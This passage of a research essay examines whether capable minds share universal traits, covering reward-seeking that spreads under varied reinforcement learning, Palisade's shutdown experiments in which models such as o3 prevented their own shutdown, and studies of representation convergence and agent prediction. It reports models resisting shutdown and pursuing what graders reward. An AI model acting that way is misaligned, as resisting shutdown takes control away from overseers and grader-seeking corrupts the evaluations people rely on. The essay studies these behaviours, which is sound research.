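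A small calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that in half of 10,000 training attempts, a model uses a trick that works only for that kind of task, and in 1% it uses a general strategy of trying to work out what the grader will reward. The model uses each trick 500 times if there are ten kinds of task, but only five times if there are a thousand. It uses the general strategy about 100 times either way. If each success makes the general strategy more likely on every later task, that strategy has far more chance to spread when the tasks are varied.

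*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

Varied training may produce a single overall aim only in minds that can form an idea of what they are being selected for. Natural selection has tested animals in extremely varied surroundings and in effect scores them all on how many descendants they leave. Yet a robin looks for worms, warmth and a mate, and shows no sign of caring how many descendants it has. It cannot pursue the score because it has no idea that there is one. Language models, however, can represent graders because their training text discusses how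 people train and test AI systems.

Even language models do not yet seem to pursue goals fully consistently. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent" but says that it increasingly resembles an attempt to perform well in training and evaluations. This is a judgement about many reported incidents rather than a measurement, but it fits the trend in o3.

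### Models that prevented a shutdown

Some of the best-known evidence that AI systems have aims of their own comes from shutdown experiments. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they went on to the next problem. The group counted how often each model prevented the shutdown in 100 runs.

| Model | No instruction to allow shutdown | Instruction to allow shutdown |
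|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 |

Two other OpenAI models also disobeyed the instruction, codex-mini in 12 runs and o4-mini in one. Later that year, Palisade tested more models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and found resistance rates as high as 97% under some wordings. Models were more likely to resist when told they would never run again.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions could explain the behaviour. The models had been asked to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it treated the problems as its main job. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The models also complied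 every time the researchers simply asked them to shut themselves down.

The reply accounts for much of the effect. If the models had strongly valued staying switched on, telling them more clearly what to prioritise should not have removed their resistance entirely. But the reply may not explain everything, because Palisade reported that in a later round of tests some models, notably Grok 4 and o3, still sometimes prevented a shutdown after it clarified its instructions.

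### Where a goal comes from

A model might resist shutdown for several reasons. It might mistakenly put an instruction to finish its task ahead of an instruction to allow the shutdown. It might be imitating human writing, in which characters who learn that they are about to die usually try to stay alive. Or it might have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, which would make survival a convergent instrumental goal. Only the last explanation attributes the resistance to the model's competence, so only that one gives us much reason to expect the same behaviour from a capable mind that had never learned from human text.

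Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Google DeepMind tested the first by changing the wording. To distinguish the other two, an experimenter could tell the model that an identical copy would finish the problems after the shutdown. A model that resisted only to get the problems solved would then have no reason to continue resisting, but one that was imitating frightened characters might resist as before. Palisade's finding about models told they would never run again fits both explanations, because the phrase might prompt imitation of such characters and also rules out finishing the task later.

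The comparison between early and late versions of o3 is more helpful in one respect, because both versions had learned from the same human writing before reinforcement learning began. That writing may have supplied the idea of a grader, but it can't by itself explain why the late version followed the grader so much more closely, so something during reinforcement learning must have made the difference.

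Reinforcement learning both made o3 more skilful and rewarded it for high scores, so the comparison does not show which was responsible. A better test would compare two models of similar skill, one trained on a few kinds of task and the other on many. If the second followed the grader much more closely, the variety of its training tasks would be a better explanation than its skill. If the two followed the grader equally closely, and more closely than a less skilful model with the same training, skill would be the likelier cause.

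## How should a prior about universality change predictions about AI?

An experiment on two versions of o3 shows what training did to o3. Anyone predicting how a future system will behave must also decide how far the result applies to other minds. That depends partly on their prior, the probability they gave to universality before they saw the evidence. Two people can read the same experiment and make different forecasts because one began by thinking that all capable minds work in much the same way and the other did not.

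### A few principles or many tricks

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that building an AI as capable as a person could take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the great ideas coming before the engineering. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who study how the mind evolved, have argued instead that human intelligence resembles a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each job. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) describes this as a disagreement about whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of solutions to special cases.

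Whether intelligence depends mostly on a few principles or on many separate tricks matters for forecasting how AI will develop, but the answer also affects universality. If it depends mostly on a few principles, there is good reason to expect unrelated minds to end up using the same ones. If it depends on many tricks, each mind might have a different selection.

Some of their evidence comes from brains. If intelligence depends on simple principles, evolution could make an animal more intelligent just by giving it more of the same brain tissue. If it depends on tricks, more of the same tissue should help little, because it wouldn't add new tricks. Brain size does correlate with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in several groups of animals, so it may be fairly easy to evolve.

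Other evidence is less favourable to simple principles. The No Free Lunch theorems of machine learning imply that no learning method beats all others in every possible world. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 will be right only in worlds where such patterns continue. General intelligence is therefore possible only if the tasks it faces have something in common. This matters less for prediction because every mind we could meet lives in the same universe. The unevenness of human abilities is a bigger problem for simple principles. People recognise faces at a glance but struggle to do long sums in their heads, which suggests that specific skills evolve more easily than general ones. Human communities also became more effective both through general methods, such as the scientific method, and through specific advances, such as potato farming and plastics.

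Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakly favours the view that intelligence rests on simple principles. To the extent that this view is right, they expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and then to improve rapidly. They also think people would be more likely to understand such systems well enough to demonstrate that they are safe. If intelligence is instead a collection of tricks, they expect gradual progress and opaque systems.

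The record since 2010 doesn't fit either set of forecasts neatly. Developers use much the same simple methods for text, images and many other tasks, and adding computing power and data to those methods has worked very well. But the resulting networks are still largely opaque. A simple method can evidently produce minds with no simple description, and it might produce quite different minds from different data.

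### Momentum or fitness

In 2018, Richard Ngo explained a similar disagreement using two scientific concepts. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely just as heavily on evolutionary fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness from its more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the view that rationality is more like momentum. He doubted this view, and thought it made the following ideas seem natural:

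- A simple but powerful theory describes intelligence in general.
- There is an ideal theory of how to make decisions.
- Artificial general intelligence will very likely be an agent.
- Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity are fundamental to the theory of knowledge.
- Given certain evidence, there is one objectively correct degree of confidence in a claim, even for a mind with limited computing power.
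- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans. (It says, roughly, that rational people who start with the same prior and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing.)
- Morality resembles mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct.
- It makes sense to ask what humanity would want after ideal reflection, and the answer doesn't depend much on arbitrary details.
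- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even when they have no clear bad consequences.

Ngo did not claim that all these ideas were false, and a person can accept some without the others. Companies have built AI agents largely because customers want them, and they would have had the same reason even if rationality were like fitness. Many company boards do well even though their votes can produce circular preferences. That is a reason to doubt the last idea on the list, but not the first.

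Ngo's own doubts came partly from the messiness of every intelligence we know, in people, animals and neural networks. One reply is that human intelligence, however messy, copes with many problems our ancestors never faced. Ngo answered that an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, but this doesn't make fitness any easier to capture in an equation.

Even if rationality is like fitness, general theories of it could be useful. Once biologists know how well each type of organism reproduces, they can prove results about how selection will change the population, but they can't use these results to work out which type will do best on a particular island. Similarly, theorems about rational agents may hold for every agent that meets their conditions without showing which real minds meet them.

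Ngo later wrote that he had come to endorse something very close to the realism he had criticised. One person's change of mind is weak evidence for the new view. But Ngo knew the arguments well and found each side convincing at different times, which is a reason to avoid a prior close to 0% or 100%.

### Can a science of intelligence exist?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* that people can understand intelligence in principle. The piece appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their 2025 book. They begin with the poor record of people who have declared natural phenomena beyond understanding. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that living things involved a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces.

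They also point to regularities. Fire burned in similar ways in many places, which was a clue that it had a general explanation long before anyone found one. Similarly, people designed nuclear reactors using brains that evolved when their ancestors were making hand axes. They didn't need to evolve a special brain region first, whereas bees can build hives but not dams.

Much about human minds is predictable even though scientists can't yet explain it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of brains can. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke several times in exactly the same words, so some stable process must be producing it. Researchers already have precise ways to measure how simple a hypothesis is and how strongly evidence supports it, and they understand all the principles behind the chess program Deep Blue.

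Yudkowsky and Soares concede that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand even after decades of study. They compare this to a burning log. We may never be able to predict which fragment will become the first ember to float away, but we can still explain what fire is.

All this makes a good case that a science of intelligence is possible, but a weaker case that capable minds are alike. Engineers understand both sailing boats and submarines, though the two work very differently. Deep Blue is completely intelligible, yet it chose its moves by examining far more positions than any human player could. The history of human technology, from hand axes to reactors, is better evidence for universality because it shows that one set of abilities can serve many purposes, but it covers only one species.

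### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much the prior matters. Suppose a trait, such as having consistent preferences, is either universal or local. If it is universal, 95% of independent capable minds have it, and if it is local, only 20% do. Minds are independent if they didn't get the trait from each other or from a shared source. The percentages assume some way of drawing minds at random, which is as hard to specify here as it was when counting possible minds.

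If half of 1,000 such traits are universal, a typical independent mind has 95% of the universal traits (475) and 20% of the local ones (100), so the chance that it has any given trait is 57.5%. If we discover that it has a particular trait, that trait is one of those 575, about 83% of which are universal. The probability that the next independent mind also has the trait then rises to 0.83 × 95% + 0.17 × 20%, or about 82%.

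The table gives the forecast for the next independent mind from three different priors.

| Prior that the trait is universal | Before any examples | After one mind with the trait | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | 46% | 74% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 93% | 95% |

A sceptic and a believer in universality still disagree widely after seeing one example, but a second, independent example brings them much closer together. Independent examples are scarce. Even apes and crows, which probably evolved planning separately, inherited neurons from the same ancestors, so they are not fully independent.

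Language models provide little evidence about whether a trait is universal, because they learn from human writing. Suppose a model trained on human text would show the trait 80% of the time if the trait were local and 95% of the time if it were universal. If we start with even odds that the trait is universal, seeing it in such a model raises the probability that an independent mind would have it from 57.5% to only about 61%. About nine of these models would provide as much evidence as one independent mind if the models were independent of one another. Models that learned from the same text are not, so nine would not be enough.

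Failing to find the trait in such a model would be more informative, and would lower the forecast to about 35%. This may apply to the models that ranked outcomes consistently but did no better work for the outcomes they ranked highest. Human writing is full of people striving for what they want, so the missing effort is more surprising than the consistent rankings. But later training might have suppressed a tendency the models picked up from text, so the missing effort is not decisive.

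The prior also matters much less for some forecasts than for others, so people who disagree deeply about universality may still make similar predictions about the next model trained on human text. With the same numbers, someone with a 10% prior would give that model an 81.5% chance of having the trait, and someone with a 90% prior would give it 93.5%. For an alien, they would give 27.5% and 87.5%.

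### Asking about traits because humans have them

People usually ask whether a trait is universal because humans have it, so humanity should not count as the first independent example of that trait. Few people ask, for instance, whether every capable mind can sense magnetic fields, as robins can.

Suppose that only 10 of 100 possible traits are universal. With the same percentages as before, humans would have nine or ten of the universal traits and about 18 of the 90 local ones, so only about a third of human traits would be universal. Someone who lists traits by looking at humans has already used the fact that humans have them. If they judge that half the listed traits are universal, they should forecast a 57.5% chance that the next independent mind has any given one. Raising that forecast to 82% because humans have the trait would count the same evidence twice.

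Our own rationality is also weak evidence that rationality is universal, because a creature that couldn't reason couldn't ask the question. Even if reasoning evolved on only one planet in a billion, everyone asking would live on one of those planets. Salamon and colleagues mention a similar worry about nervous systems, which may have required a coincidence so unlikely that it never happens on most worlds with life. However rare the coincidence was, we would find ourselves on a world where it had happened. Other minds are better evidence if we would have studied them whether or not they had the trait.

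### Do separate networks form the same picture of the world?

Neural networks could be useful evidence if different training leads them to the same results. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that the representations of different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text.

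Huh and colleagues suggest several pressures that could lead different models to represent the world in similar ways. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are better at finding the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions. This is a version of the selection claim, applied to how minds represent the world.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption using the language model, then counted the matches. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3. Better language models tended to score higher, but the scores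 reached only 0.16. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but they leave open whether it amounts to strong agreement.

Larger networks may also get higher similarity scores because of how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks produce longer lists of numbers, which raises some measures of similarity even for unrelated networks. Deeper networks have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a good match by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

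But the nearest-neighbour score depends on how many pictures there are to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both match a car with the same other car because there are few to choose from. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed fairly well in the large collections. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady as the collection grew when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of it instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details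 differently.

Other studies find more agreement by comparing different features of the representations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly agree on which items are linked, both locally and across the whole collection, but agree much less on the distances between them. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared the directions between items, such as from "cat" to "dog". They rotated one model's representations to fit another's, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Pairs of language models averaged 0.91, pairs of vision models 0.73, and mixed pairs 0.49. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

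Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that several of these studies disagree because their tests differ in strictness. Two railway maps can show the same stations next to each other but different distances between them. Shi and colleagues also find that Gröger and colleagues' correction for searching many layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. In You and colleagues' test of the whole collection, about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test adds little to the evidence about neighbours. It is still unclear whether representations are converging as a whole.

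### What shared data can explain

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they had arrived at the same representations independently. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and varied how much each pair had in common. The networks were usually more similar when they had trained on more of the same examples.

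Li and colleagues then gave both networks the same images and varied only the task. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In one version, one network learned to identify the shape and the other the digit. In another, both learned to identify the shape, digit and colour. The networks were more similar when their tasks overlapped more. Across the experiments, similarity was most strongly related to overlap when data and tasks overlapped together.

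Large language models share much of their training data. Li and colleagues note that the developers of GPT, Llama and PaLM all used Wikipedia, collections of books and parts of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Koepke and colleagues found agreement between models on broad categories, which they say is to be expected when models are trained on overlapping internet data. Even a network trained only on photographs learns from scenes that people chose to photograph. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make AI resemble people, and that designs may succeed because they suit the available computer hardware. Current networks could therefore converge even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible.

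So the 78 vision models provide much less evidence than 78 independent minds would. The experiment with shapes and digits better supports universality, since it suggests that similar demands can make networks more alike even when their data stay the same. But the networks in each pair also had the same design, and we can't assume that an alien mind would share it.

The world-model theorems give some reason to expect that agents who succeed at many long tasks in the same environment will know similar things about it. But these agents could still disagree about what to do, just as two generals can plan opposite campaigns from the same accurate map.

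### Predicting an agent that is known to be rational

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even if we were certain a system was rational and knew its goal, its past behaviour might not reveal what it would do in a new setting.

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximise the number of patients who do well. It has learned the exact success rates for its current patients, 40% for treatment A and 60% for treatment B, so it prefers B. It then gets new patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had. Two theories of the disease fit all observations so far but imply different success rates for the new patients.

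| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, under either theory | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one theory | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other theory | 80% | 40% |

A rational AI that believed the first theory would choose B, and one that believed the second would choose A. An observer who has seen the AI treat only the earlier patients can't tell which theory it believes.

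The observer can still put limits on the AI's opinion. For the 40% of earlier patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, treatment with B instead of A adds successes equal to 20% of all patients. Nobody knows what would happen to the other 60% at that blood pressure, so B could add or remove successes equal to as much as 60% of all patients. The AI must therefore believe that B's overall advantage is between −40 and +80 percentage points. Because that range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't use it to predict which treatment the AI will choose.

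The prediction would be easier if the new setting were more familiar. Suppose 90% of the earlier patients had the relevant blood pressure, and B's advantage among them came to 27 points overall. The remaining 10% could reduce that by no more than ten points, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. At the other extreme, Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something has changed, but nobody specifies how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

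More realistic assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about its earlier patients could be slightly wrong, the possible range for B's advantage widens to between −55 and +88 points. The range also widens if the AI pursues something that only tends to go with good health. If nobody knows how its goal is related to health, any preference is possible. An AI that only roughly maximises its goal is even harder to predict, because it may not reliably reject a slightly worse option.

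Observers can narrow the range by watching the AI in several settings or by learning more about what affects what. The world-model theorems are consistent with this result, because they let an observer test an agent on a large set of goals or changes instead of watching it in one setting. A stronger prior that all capable minds are rational would not help here, since a rational AI could believe either theory of the disease. The observer would do better to show the AI a few simulated patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses.
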